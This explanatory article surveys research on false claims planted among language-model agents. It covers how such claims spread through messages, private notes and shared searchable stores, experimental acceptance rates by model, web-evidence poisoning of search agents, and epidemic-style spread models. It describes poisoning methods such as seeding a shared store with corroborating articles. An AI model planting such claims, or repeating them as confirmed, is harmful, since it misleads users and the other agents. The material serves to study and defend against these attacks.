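# How planted false claims spread and persist among language-model agents

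## Language-model agents, their memories and their message channels

A planted claim is a false factual statement that someone deliberately introduces into a group of conversing AI agents through one of its members. Since 2024, researchers have studied such claims mainly in simulations, often with only five or six agents. They count how many of the other agents start stating the claim as true, look for notes and documents that retain it, and check whether it persists after its source stops sending messages. The results depend heavily on how an agent receives text and how much of that text it keeps.

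### Agents and their context

A language model is a program that takes text as input and produces a likely continuation. Training sets its weights, the numerical parameters of the network, and ordinary use does not change them. An agent is a language model run in a loop. At each turn, the surrounding program gathers some text, passes it to the model, and carries out the actions the output calls for, such as messaging another agent, searching the web, or writing a note to a file. In its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, Anthropic defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent community is a group of agents that exchange messages and may share a store of information.

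The text that the model receives at a given turn is its context. It usually holds standing instructions, the task, recent messages, search results and any notes that the program has added. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, write an agent's choice of action as

*a* = π(*o*, *m*, *Q*)

where π is the agent's decision rule, which the language model computes, *o* is what the agent observes at that moment (including the part of the message history it can see), *m* is the text fetched from its memory, and *Q* is the task. A message from last week can affect today's answer only if the message, or something derived from it, turns up again among these inputs.

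An agent's context often does not hold everything the agent has read, because the context window has a maximum length. Anthropic also reports that models recall details less accurately as the window fills. It attributes this partly to the design of the network, which relates every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other, so that *n* tokens give *n*² pairs. Developers therefore keep cutting the context down. One method is compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that is close to the limit and continues from the summary alone. Another is to have the agent write notes to a file outside the window and read them back later. The agent loses anything that neither the summary nor the notes preserve. If an agent reads a false claim in a chat and the program then clears its context without saving anything, the agent is in the same state as one that never saw the chat.

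### Where a claim can sit

Outside the weights, a claim can sit in the running conversation, in one agent's private memory, or in a store that several agents use.

The conversation is the most short-lived of these. In some experiments every agent reads every message, as in a group chat; in others each agent reads only messages from its neighbours in a fixed network. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls conversational information short-term memory, since it has no lasting effect once the session ends. Long-term memory carries over into later sessions. A prompt injection is a set of hostile instructions hidden in a text that the agent reads. According to the paper, it must be in the context each time it is to work, while a false entry in long-term memory needs to be written successfully only once.

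Private memory consists of notes or summaries that one agent keeps and no other agent reads. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a typical version in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, a study of 540 planted claims. In every round, each agent writes a public message of at most 30 words and rewrites a private note of at most 300. The note summarizes the discussion, the agent's own reasoning and the material it has read, so it carries forward the agent's interpretation of a claim along with the claim. Private notes cannot spread anything by themselves, because knowledge moves between agents with separate memories only through explicit communication (*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, 2026).

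Shared memory removes that step. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for systems with several users, defines it as a single store that every agent can read and write. In practice the store may be a database of notes, a folder of files, or a collection of web pages that agents can search and add to. Some systems check statements before adding them to the store. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test system of this kind for *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. In a decision called admission, the system applies a rule to each candidate statement and either promotes it, requests more evidence, keeps it private or abstains. Only promotion changes the store, and from the next round every agent can retrieve the promoted statement.

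These arrangements can be combined, and "memory" is not always permanent. *PiSAs* includes a hybrid in which each agent has a private store and access to the shared one, but both last only for a single run.

### Retrieval

A store soon holds more text than fits in a context window, so the program has to select passages through a procedure called retrieval. It first cuts long documents into passages and indexes them. It then compares each question with every indexed passage by shared words, similarity of meaning, or both. It ranks the passages and copies the top *k* into the model's input, where *k* is a small number chosen in advance, and the model answers with this added text. Engineers call this whole process retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

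In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the query is the claim itself and retrieval returns three results (*k* = 3). The agent has to judge each result from its title and an excerpt, and the results don't include who wrote a page or which earlier page it drew on. *Generative Agents* (2023), an earlier simulation of a small town inhabited by language-model agents, used retrieval on each agent's own diary. The program recorded everything an agent perceived in its diary and fetched only the entries that scored highest for the current situation, because the full diary would not fit in the context window and would not help the model even if it did.

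Hu and colleagues distinguish RAG from agent memory because RAG usually consults a fixed body of knowledge, while a memory changes as the agent acts. This distinction blurs in an agent community with a shared store, because the agents search the same store they write to. A remark from one round can then appear as a search result in the next.

### What counts as a planted claim

The planting agent is the agent that introduces a planted claim; papers also call it a "fabricator", "injected agent" or "deceiver". Experimenters have created such agents in different ways. Yu and colleagues instructed the agent to maintain that the claim is true and to persuade the others. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, altered the weights of one agent's model so that it gave the false answer as its own, while its instructions were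 the same harmless ones given to the other agents.

The studies also used different kinds of false claims. Ju and colleagues used statements that contradict recorded facts, such as that the baseball player Kenny Lofton plays football. The later study used claims about things that do not exist, such as an invented member of a real pop group, so a model has no stored fact about the thing itself that contradicts the claim.

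An agent is honest if it has not been instructed or modified to favour the claim. The term refers only to the agent's role, so an honest agent may still accept the claim and repeat it.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studies groups in which no agent intends to deceive but some have read a false passage. Its results apply in part to planted claims, because an honest mistake and a planted claim can look the same to the agents that receive them. But a mistaken agent can be persuaded to drop its error, whereas the planting agent in Yu and colleagues' study is instructed to hold its position against any counter-evidence.

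A planted claim also differs from a self-copying instruction. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines ideas and goals that lead the agents adopting them to pass them on, often by writing them into memory files with a request that the next reader do the same. The sentence "this filter removes lead" contains no such request. Agents that repeat it do so because they report what they take to be true, or because the rules of the simulation make them report it. In Yu and colleagues' main experiments, every honest agent that accepts the planted claim publishes an article supporting it, so some of the copying results from the experimental design.

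### Origins of the question

*Generative Agents* showed that news can pass between agents when word of one character's candidacy for mayor spread through a simulated town in ordinary conversation. The news was true within the simulation, and nobody was attacking the agents. Two papers from 2024 studied the same mechanism as a security problem. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) showed that a single manipulated image in one agent's memory bank could spread through a simulated population of up to a million agents, though it spread harmful behaviour rather than a belief about the world. A few months later, Ju and colleagues studied the spread of false factual claims. They placed one altered agent in a chat group, measured how often the others gave its false answers, and then tested whether the stored chat logs still misled agents after the conversation ended.

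### Measuring acceptance

The usual measure is the acceptance rate, the share of honest agents that state the planted claim as true when asked. Yu and colleagues have each agent choose between accept, reject and uncertain in every round *t*, and compute

*R*(*t*) = (honest agents answering "accept" in round *t*) / (all honest agents)

*R* excludes the planting agent, which accepts the claim by construction. With five honest agents, each one that changes its answer moves *R* by 20 percentage points. *R* measures the answers agents give when forced to choose, which is the most an outside observer can readily check.

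The average acceptance rate doesn't show whether the honest agents in a group agreed or split, so the same study also gives the share of claims that all honest agents accepted. For Claude Opus 5 in a fully connected network, the average acceptance rate was 47.2% and the unanimous share was 45.6%, so almost all the acceptance came from groups in which every honest agent accepted the claim. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the two figures were 64.7% and 54.3%, so more of the acceptance came from split groups.

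These numbers are hard to interpret without the direct-question baseline, which is the share of answers accepting the claim when a model is asked alone, with no messages, search results or memory. If 45% of agents accept a claim after ten rounds of discussion, the discussion accounts for little of that acceptance if the baseline was 40%, but nearly all of it if the baseline was zero. Across the ten models that Yu and colleagues tested, the baseline ranged from 0.0% to 9.1%, and acceptance after ten rounds ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%. Chance agreement or a general tendency to say yes cannot explain a gap that large. However, the baseline is low partly because the researchers had screened their claims with another small model, Qwen3-4B, and dropped any that it accepted unprompted.

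A model that rarely gives a particular false answer at baseline may still often fail to give the correct one. When Ju and colleagues asked Vicuna 7B questions about recorded facts without any context, it gave the false answer 1.5% of the time and the correct one only 50.5% of the time. When the prompt supplied the false answer with no argument for it, the model gave that answer 47.7% of the time. With supporting evidence that the model itself had made up, the rate rose to 87.1%.

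Those increases involved only one model and one prompt, with no community of agents. The direct-question baseline can therefore show that exposure to the claim had an effect, but not whether conversation among the agents added anything. Becker and colleagues argue that testing this requires a comparison with agents that received the same false text but did not talk. They compared three-agent debates, in which one agent had read a false passage, with a majority vote over three separate answers, one of them given after reading the same passage. The debates did no better than the vote. They seemed robust because the two agents that had not read the passage outnumbered the one that had.

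Papers also differ in what they count, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Ju and colleagues report "accuracy" against the planted answer, so a higher figure means more false answers. Li and colleagues measure how often a separate agent adopts the planted claim when it answers from the shared store alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues grade what an agent has written in its memory file by the end of the run.

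### One claim from planting to correction

In an invented example, six agents advise hikers on equipment. They exchange messages, keep private notes and share a searchable library of reviews. The product in the example is the Tarnwick 40, a pocket water filter that does not exist.

**Planting.** Agent A tells its neighbours that the Tarnwick 40 removes lead from stream water, and repeats the claim in a review it adds to the library. Agent A is the claim's only source so far.

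**Acceptance.** Agent B searches the library and finds A's review next to pages on real filters, none of which mentions a Tarnwick. It answers "uncertain". Two other agents then accept the claim and write their own reviews. In the next round, B's search returns three reviews that praise the filter, and B answers "accept". Yu and colleagues recorded the same sequence in a trial with GPT-5.5 agents and an invented wristband. One agent first objected that there was not enough independent evidence, then accepted the claim when its search returned three articles, one by the planting agent and two by other agents in the group.

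**Storage.** B notes in its private memory that several reviews confirm the filter, and it publishes its own review. Both are examples of write-back, in which an honest agent stores or publishes a claim it took from others, making the claim available for retrieval again. If the library had an admission rule, the rule would have to classify B's review at this point as either new evidence or repetition.

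**Retrieval.** Later, a hiker asks agent C about lead in stream water. C has never exchanged a message with A. The library returns B's review among the top results, the text goes into C's context, and C recommends the Tarnwick 40.

**Withdrawal.** The operators notice that A is unreliable and switch it off. In experiments, withdrawal likewise means that the planting agent stops acting while existing texts and memories remain. The reviews by A, B and the others are still in the library, and B's note still refers to several confirmations.

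**Correction.** Someone establishes that the filter does not exist. The operators can notify every agent, add a refutation to the library, or delete the false reviews. To delete the reviews, they must first find them. A's review is easy to identify, but B's bears B's name and cites nobody. Unless the system has recorded each statement's lineage, meaning which earlier statement it came from, nothing connects B's review to A.

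## How a shared searchable store widens the spread

A page in a shared store reaches any agent whose search matches it, including agents that have never exchanged a message with the author, while a chat message reaches only the agents connected to its sender. To measure this effect, Yu and colleagues gave their agents a simulated web they could search and add pages to, alongside a message network and private notes. They repeated the experiment with some of these channels switched off.

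### The simulated web

Each trial has one claim and six agents, one that plants the claim and five that are honest. Each claim is that an invented thing belongs to a larger group, such as a product in a company's range. The web starts with about seven genuine pages per claim on related subjects. For a claim about the "Xiaomi Smart Band Rowan", for example, these pages describe wristbands that Xiaomi really sells. None of the pages mentions the invented thing, so at first nothing on the web supports or denies the claim.

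Only the planting agent acts in round 0. It searches the clean web, sends its neighbours a message in favour of the claim, and publishes an article of 200 to 300 words that must state the claim outright. Because the agent can see the genuine pages as it writes, it can include true details in the article. In a trial about "Project Bindweed", an invented Amazon division for drone research, the planting agent's article cited Amazon's real 2022 logistics spending.

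Ten ordinary rounds follow, each with four steps:

1. **Search.** Each agent searches the web as it stood after the previous round and receives three titles with excerpts.
2. **Speak.** It answers "accept", "reject" or "uncertain" and writes a short message to its neighbours.
3. **Update memory.** It rewrites its private note.
4. **Publish.** The planting agent adds another article. An honest agent adds one if it has accepted the claim.

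In symbols, agent *i* produces an answer *s* and a message *m* in round *t*:

(*sᵢ*(*t*), *mᵢ*(*t*)) = π(*q*, *Vᵢ*(*t* − 1), *Wᵢ*(*t*), *Mᵢ*(*t* − 1))

Here *q* is the claim, *V* is what the neighbours answered and wrote in the previous round, *W* is the set of search results and *M* is the private note. An agent's writing can influence the others only from the next round on. In round 1, therefore, the only page on the web that supports the claim is the planting agent's.

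Take the invented Tarnwick 40 filter again. If two of the five honest agents accept the claim in round 1, the acceptance rate *R*(1) is 2/5 = 40%. If two more accept it in round 2, *R*(2) = 4/5 = 80%. If the fifth agent never accepts it and the other four don't change their answers, *R*(10) is also 80%, and the claim doesn't count as unanimously accepted. The researchers average *R*(10) over all 540 claims, so each of their main figures is based on about 2,700 answers.

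### Reach by model

Yu and colleagues tested ten models. Four Qwen3 models from Alibaba and two Llama models from Meta have downloadable weights. The other four are Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. "8B" in an open model's name means it has eight billion weights. The table gives acceptance rates as percentages. Its last column comes from a separate run on 100 of the claims, in which the planting agent always used Qwen3-8B.

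| Model | Asked alone | Ten rounds, average of three networks | Ten rounds, fully connected | Fully connected, Qwen3-8B planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 85.0 | 84.4 | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2 | 90.0 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 94.5 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1 | 67.5 | 64.7 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0 | 68.7 | 68.3 | 74.4 |
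| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2 | 35.1 | 34.0 | 17.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6 | 39.9 | 47.2 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 50.4 | 52.3 | 30.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2 | 88.1 | 87.7 | 73.2 |

Even the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 5, accepted about one claim in 540 on its own but roughly a third of them in a group. The lowest acceptance rate in any single network was 33.7%, for Claude Opus 5 in two loosely linked communities. For most models, the shape of the network affected how fast the claims spread more than how far they eventually spread.

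The direct-question baseline poorly predicts how often a model accepts planted claims in the group. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest baseline but ranks in the middle for group acceptance. Qwen3-32B accepted nothing when asked alone but has the highest group acceptance, so testing it alone would have missed the problem.

Model size gives no consistent protection either. Within the Qwen family, average acceptance rises from 85.0% to 94.5% between 8 and 32 billion weights, then falls to 91.2% for the largest model. The two Llama models have about the same acceptance rate. Yu and colleagues suggest that broader knowledge gives a model more ways to fit in a new claim, but they did not test this explanation.

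In the main trials, all six agents ran on the same model, so honest agents on Claude Opus 5 faced a planting agent on Claude Opus 5. In mixed groups with the small Qwen3-8B as the planting agent, acceptance by honest Claude Opus 5 agents fell from 47.2% to 10.0%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also accepted much less, while Llama-3.1-8B accepted more. Chance is unlikely to explain a 37-point drop in a sample of 100 claims, with 25 from each level of plausibility. Perhaps Qwen3-8B writes less convincing articles, or perhaps a model finds text in its own style more convincing. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. A small planting agent can mislead some agents on much stronger models, but the main figures for those models were measured against a stronger planting agent.

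Stronger models sometimes refuse to plant false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to write the opening article for 13 of the 540 claims, and Claude Opus 5 refused for three. The other eight models never refused.

One planting agent can already put an article in front of every agent, and adding more raised acceptance only slightly. With five honest agents on Qwen3-8B, acceptance rose from 84.4% with one planting agent to 88.5% with five. In groups of ten, acceptance was 83.4% with one planting agent and nine honest agents, and 89.4% with five of each.

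### Which channel carries the claim

Yu and colleagues ran all 540 claims with every combination of the three channels, using Qwen3-8B in a fully connected network.

| Channels available | Acceptance (%) | Claims that all five accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Private memory | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Conversation | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Conversation and memory | 29.8 | 24.4 |
| Web search | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| Web search and memory | 86.0 | 84.6 |
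| Web search and conversation | 88.2 | 87.6 |
| All three | 84.4 | 81.7 |

For this model, false claims spread mainly through the searchable web. Memory alone leaves acceptance near the baseline of 4.1%, because an agent with no messages or search results has only its own earlier thoughts to write down. Conversation alone raises acceptance to about a quarter. Whenever agents can search, acceptance is at least 84%, and adding the other channels changes it by only a few points.

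Several differences between a message and a page could explain the gap. The planting agent can write 30 words in a message and a few hundred in an article, although searchers see only an excerpt. A message comes from a labelled participant in a discussion, while a page appears as a titled source, with no sign that the same participant wrote it. The search query is the claim itself, so an article that states the claim outright ranks well. The ablation doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

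With web search alone, the two columns are almost identical. 85.0% of agents accepted the claim they were given, and all five agents accepted 84.8% of claims. Five agents on one model send the same query, receive the same three results and nearly always give the same answer, so their agreement is little more evidence than a single answer would be. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that agents that share a model family or a retrieval corpus may supply much less independent information than their number suggests.

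Acceptance was still 83.1% when honest agents never published, so write-back is not essential to this result. But Qwen3-8B accepts most claims at the first reading, and agents on more cautious models may depend more on the copies that accumulate later. In the Project Bindweed trial, an honest agent on Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the claim once a second article named the division, much as the GPT-5.5 agent had changed its answer about the invented wristband. The Sonnet agent called the two articles independent confirmations and published its own article saying that the evidence had grown substantially. Nobody has published the channel ablation for Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.5, so it is not known how far the web dominates for those models.

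### Plausibility and subject

The 540 claims fall into four levels of plausibility. A highly plausible claim describes an ordinary addition to a familiar group, and a moderately plausible claim describes an unusual but feasible change. An implausible claim is very unexpected but doesn't break any hard rule. An impossible claim violates a definition, an institutional constraint or a physical law. The percentages below are averages over the four Qwen models and three networks.

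| Level | Example | Asked alone | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly plausible | A new Xiaomi wristband | 2.4 | 97.8 |
| Moderately plausible | An Amazon division for drone research | 1.3 | 96.0 |
| Implausible | A working electronic computer in a layer 20,000 years old | 0.4 | 83.9 |
| Impossible | A largest prime number | 0.0 | 82.4 |

Acceptance falls a little as claims become stranger, mostly between the second level and the third. After ten rounds, however, Llama-3.1-8B accepted more of the impossible claims (57.9%) than of the merely implausible ones (52.4%).

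Acceptance also varied by subject, averaging 98.1% for claims about commerce and 72.4% for claims about mathematics in the Qwen family. In the Llama and Claude families, acceptance was also lower for claims about mathematics and science than for most others. New products appear all the time, as Yu and colleagues point out, so one more doesn't stand out. The effects of subject and plausibility may overlap, because a mathematical claim can contradict a definition or a proof, which a claim about a snack or a car rarely does.

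### Whether acceptance is a mistake

If an agent has never heard of a product but finds three articles describing it and none disputing it, the agent has some reason to think the product exists. People learn about most new products this way. A model also cannot rule out something that appeared after its training ended. On this view, the agents in the experiment responded sensibly to planted evidence.

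In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed four models news reports about invented people and asked whether the claims in them were true. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the false claims after seeing a single report, but all four models accepted true claims at nearly the same rates as false ones. A model that knows nothing about a person has little to go on except the report, so its acceptance rate measures how readily it trusts reports rather than how well it detects lies.

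An agent that discarded everything it found suspicious would also lose much of its real news. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave models news passages one at a time and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones.

Several articles are stronger evidence for a claim than one only if they are independent. Suppose an agent gives a product a 10% chance of existing before reading anything, and an article about the product is four times as likely to appear if the product exists as if it does not. The odds start at 1 to 9. One article moves them to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. Three articles by writers who each checked for themselves multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which gives 64 to 9, or about 88%. If two of the three only restate the other one, the probability stays at 31% because they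 add no evidence.

Some models treat copies of a report as extra evidence. When Metales and colleagues replaced one report with three identical ones from different outlets, acceptance of false claims rose from 6% to 71% in Llama 3.2, a model with three billion weights, and from 21% to 90% in Microsoft's phi4. A note explaining that all the reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference to either model, but it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 76% to zero. Without a note, Gemini accepted every false claim that came in three differently worded reports.

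That last result matters for the simulated web because the agents there write their articles from scratch. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that most models strongly discount exact repetitions, but a reworded article doesn't look like a repetition.

Newer models can count each source once if they know which reports share a source. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol six reports from two labelled sources and told them to count only the earliest report from each. In one setting, both models gave the answer the rule required in all 744 cases. The rule was a poor one there because reports from the same source erred independently, and following it moved the models' answers further from the true probabilities. To weigh a second article properly, an agent needs to know how it depends on the first,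 and the agents in the simulated web cannot find this out.

Without that information, the models could still have answered "uncertain". Models sometimes suspect that a claim is false but fail to act on the suspicion. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), most models called an invented concept fake in 62% to 95% of trials when asked directly, yet it still influenced their rankings. Such suspicion doesn't prove good judgement, since models also flag a lot of genuine news as fake, but it does show that they didn't have to accept the concept.

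The impossible claims are a harder test, because an agent can reject them without searching for anything. A lack of web pages doesn't excuse an agent for overlooking Euclid's proof, more than two thousand years old, that there are infinitely many primes. In one trial, an honest agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash found an article about the largest prime, cited Euclid and rejected the claim. The Qwen models nonetheless accepted 82.4% of the impossible claims, compared with 97.8% of the ordinary ones. The drop would probably have been much larger if the agents had seriously weighed the impossible claims against what they knew.

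The wording weakens this test, however. The claim about primes is that a 2024 paper identified a number as the largest prime. Papers do contain false results, so an agent could accept that such a paper exists and still believe Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. Similarly, the claim about the ancient computer is that an expedition's register catalogued the object as a working computer. The 82.4% figure may therefore overstate how often the Qwen models came to believe something impossible. A better test would assert the impossible thing directly. Even if the agents believed only that the paper existed, they accepted a paper that nobody wrote, and they demanded hardly more support for a paper contradicting Euclid than for a new wristband.

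The objection also depends on the web containing nothing that contradicts the claim. Under the main rule, agents that reject a claim publish nothing, though acceptance was still 80.4% when they could publish. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) studied a store in which true and false accounts circulated together. Four models wrote articles from a mixture of both, and one version of the experiment gave them their earlier articles as source material. Compared with supplying outside material instead, this raised the share of articles containing the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points and lowered the share endorsing it by 8.33 points.

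One-sided stores also occur outside simulations. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) chose 56 topics on which the live web had little or no reliable material and published one page on each. The page turned up in 31% of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited the page included a warning. Contrary evidence is normally absent for an invented product, because nobody writes a page to deny something they have never heard of. An agent that treats this absence as support is most easily misled by the claims that take the least effort to invent.

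### Results on later models

Several models in the main experiment are no longer current. Tests of newer models cover only part of the process. In these tests, a system searches, reads a planted page and answers, but there is no community of honest agents to republish the claim.

In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) let ten models search 72,039 genuine pages and 770 added pages that promoted fake brands. They counted a model as fooled if it had seen such a page and then recommended the brand, even weakly. When the pages included ratings, certificates and user feedback instead of simply asserting the brand's merits, the fooled rate rose from 33.3% to 46.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 26.6% to 31.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, and from 29.7% to 51.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly older than the Opus 5 in the community experiment.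 Kimi K3's rate fell from 37.5% to 35.9%. On average, the ten models got worse at recognizing the bad evidence as its apparent support grew, which Bi and colleagues call the corroboration trap.

These rates are well below those of the Qwen3 models in the simulated web, but the tasks differ. A shopper's question has many genuine answers that the fake brand has to compete with. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) tested twelve models and found the same dependence on competition. One altered page among the search results fooled the models at most 27% of the time, while altering all of the top three raised the maximum to 73.8%. The models were easier to fool about products they had little stable knowledge of.

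Newer models accept planted text more readily when it answers the exact question. Zhang and Stadie wrote false news articles relevant to forecasting questions and placed one at the top of what each model read. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had contradicted the article. Claude Sonnet 5, which had the lowest average acceptance in the community experiment, reversed 75%. A forecast is a weaker commitment than a statement that something exists. Many of these forecasts were also close to zero, and 17% of the opposed ones changed sign when the researchers simply reran the same question. A genuine article in the same position had about a third of the effect, so the models were not simply reacting to any new document.

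The same study also measured how often a system finds the planted article by itself. On stock questions, a program that searched once retrieved it in 17% of runs. In the AIA Forecaster, where ten agents search separately before a supervisor settles the forecast, at least one agent retrieved it in 88%. The agents word their queries differently, so together they find what a single query misses. The share of reversed forecasts on stock questions stayed at 33% with the wider search, because each agent read the article among some twenty other passages. On political questions, the wider search raised the share from 31% to 63%.

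## Mathematical models of spread and the effect of network shape

Researchers have used epidemiological models to describe how a claim passes between agents. These models treat the claim as an infection that travels along the links of a network, and they predict that the network's shape can determine whether the claim spreads at all. Experiments in which agents only exchange messages largely support this prediction, but the shape matters much less when agents also search a shared store.

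### The basic model

Let *sᵢ*(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*. In the contact matrix *A*, the entry *aᵢⱼ* is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s messages and 0 otherwise. In each round, an agent holding the claim persuades a given reader with probability β and, with probability δ, drops the claim because it forgets it, checks it or changes its mind.

If an agent doesn't yet hold the claim, its neighbour *j* persuades it with probability β*sⱼ*, where *sⱼ* is the probability that *j* holds the claim and β is the probability that a neighbour holding the claim persuades the agent. The neighbour fails with probability 1 − β*sⱼ*. If the neighbours act independently, the probability that they all fail is the product of their failure probabilities, and the agent adopts the claim with probability 1 minus that product. For example, if β is 0.2 and the agent has two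 neighbours that each hold the claim with probability 0.5, each neighbour fails with probability 0.9 and both fail with probability 0.81, so the agent adopts the claim with probability 0.19.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, combine adoption and dropping in one equation:

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *aᵢⱼ* *sⱼ*(*t*))]

The first term covers an agent that held the claim and kept it, and the second covers one that didn't hold the claim and just adopted it.

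The equation describes an average over many runs. Single groups can look quite different, as in the nearly all-or-nothing results Yu and colleagues found for Claude Opus 5. The assumption that neighbours act independently is also doubtful when they all run on the same model and read the same pages.

### The growth threshold

A claim that starts with one agent in a large group is rare at first, so every *sᵢ* is small. The equation then becomes much simpler. The factor 1 − *sᵢ* is close to 1, and the adoption chance is close to the sum of the separate chances, β Σⱼ *aᵢⱼ* *sⱼ*. With two neighbours at 1% each and β = 0.2, for instance, the exact value is 0.003996 and the sum is 0.004. Writing all the probabilities as one vector **s** gives

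**s**(*t* + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ) *I* + β*A*] **s**(*t*)

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Each round multiplies the vector by the same matrix. In a network where every agent can reach every other, the probabilities soon grow or shrink by a fixed factor per round, 1 − δ + βρ(*A*), where ρ(*A*) is the largest eigenvalue of the contact matrix. The claim grows if this factor is above 1, that is, if

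βρ(*A*) > δ

The eigenvalue ρ(*A*) works like an effective number of neighbours. In a fully connected group of six, every agent has five neighbours and ρ is exactly 5. In a star, a central agent is linked to five outer agents that have no other links. The centre can send a claim to all five, and on the next step all five can send it back. Two steps therefore multiply it by 5, so ρ is √5, or about 2.24. In a line, the inner agents have two neighbours and the end agents have one, so ρ is slightly below 2.

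With β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the same six agents give three different results:

| Network of six agents | ρ(*A*) | βρ(*A*) | Factor per round | Early course of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | Grows |
| Star | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.95 | Dies out |
| Line | 1.80 | 0.36 | 0.86 | Dies out |

The agents are equally susceptible to the claim in all three networks, and only the links differ. In the fully connected group, growth slows as fewer agents are left to persuade, and under the full equation the share of agents holding the claim settles at about 41%. In the line, the claim falls to half its initial level in about five rounds. In the star this takes about 13 rounds, so researchers who stopped an experiment after ten rounds would still find the claim at more than half its initial level and might wrongly conclude that it would persist.

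The threshold is also less sharp in small groups than in the formula, because chance can end a growing spread or keep a shrinking one going. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, simulated a related model with 32 simple programmed agents and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven of them came to assert the claim. In their model, a claim should spread when the threshold quantity is above 1. At 0.64, outbreaks still occurred in 4.6% of runs, and at 1.20 they occurred in only 19.6%.

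### A planting agent that never gives up

The threshold applies only if every agent can drop the claim. A planting agent with instructions to defend the claim doesn't drop it, so its probability of believing the claim stays at 1. Each of its neighbours then has a chance of at least β of adopting the claim in every round, however few other agents believe it. The claim therefore can't die out for good in any network that connects the planting agent to others.

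With the same β and δ, the full equation settles at these levels when one of the six agents is such a planting agent:

| Network | Position of the planting agent | Average among the five honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Any | 48% |
| Star | Centre | 29% |
| Star | Outer position | 17% |
| Line | End | 10% |

In the line network, the level falls from 31% next to the agent that planted the claim to 1% at the far end. The network's shape no longer determines whether the claim survives, but it still affects how many agents hold it.

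After the planting agent is removed, the threshold applies again, but only to the network of honest agents. Five fully connected agents have ρ = 4, so βρ is 0.8, which exceeds δ, and the claim survives at about 31%. In the other cases the claim dies out. This prediction covers only messages, and it changes if the planting agent has left articles in a shared store.

### An earlier model with random pairs

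In 2024, Gu and colleagues used an infection model to describe how their manipulated image spread among up to a million agents. The agents had no fixed neighbours. In each round the program paired them at random, and one agent in each pair asked a question while the other answered. Only the questioner could pass the image on.

If a share *c* of the agents carries the image, a pair consists of a carrier asking a non-carrier with probability *c*(1 − *c*). The number of pairs is half the number of agents. With a transmission chance β and a recovery chance γ per round, the share changes at the rate

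d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

If β > 2γ, the image spreads and the share of carriers approaches 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise the share falls to zero. This condition is the network threshold with ½ in place of ρ(*A*), because an agent is the questioner in a chat only half the time.

The model also predicts that the time needed for the image to spread grows with the logarithm of the number of agents. The image reached almost all of one million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. By the formula, a billion agents would take about 14 more rounds if transmission were certain and no agent recovered. In this simulation, an agent recovered when newer images pushed the manipulated one out of its fixed-size album.

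The image suited the model unusually well because the program copied the file unchanged from one album to the next, whereas an agent that repeats a factual claim usually rewords it.

### How well the model fits real runs

Xie and colleagues first tested their equation with a meaningless codeword. Five agents exchanged messages for five rounds, with 20 trials per network, and an agent counted as infected once its output contained the exact codeword. The researchers then searched for the values of β and δ that brought the equation's curve closest to the observed average.

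| Network of five agents | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Typical error (percentage points) | Final share infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 3 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 3 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 7 | 82% |
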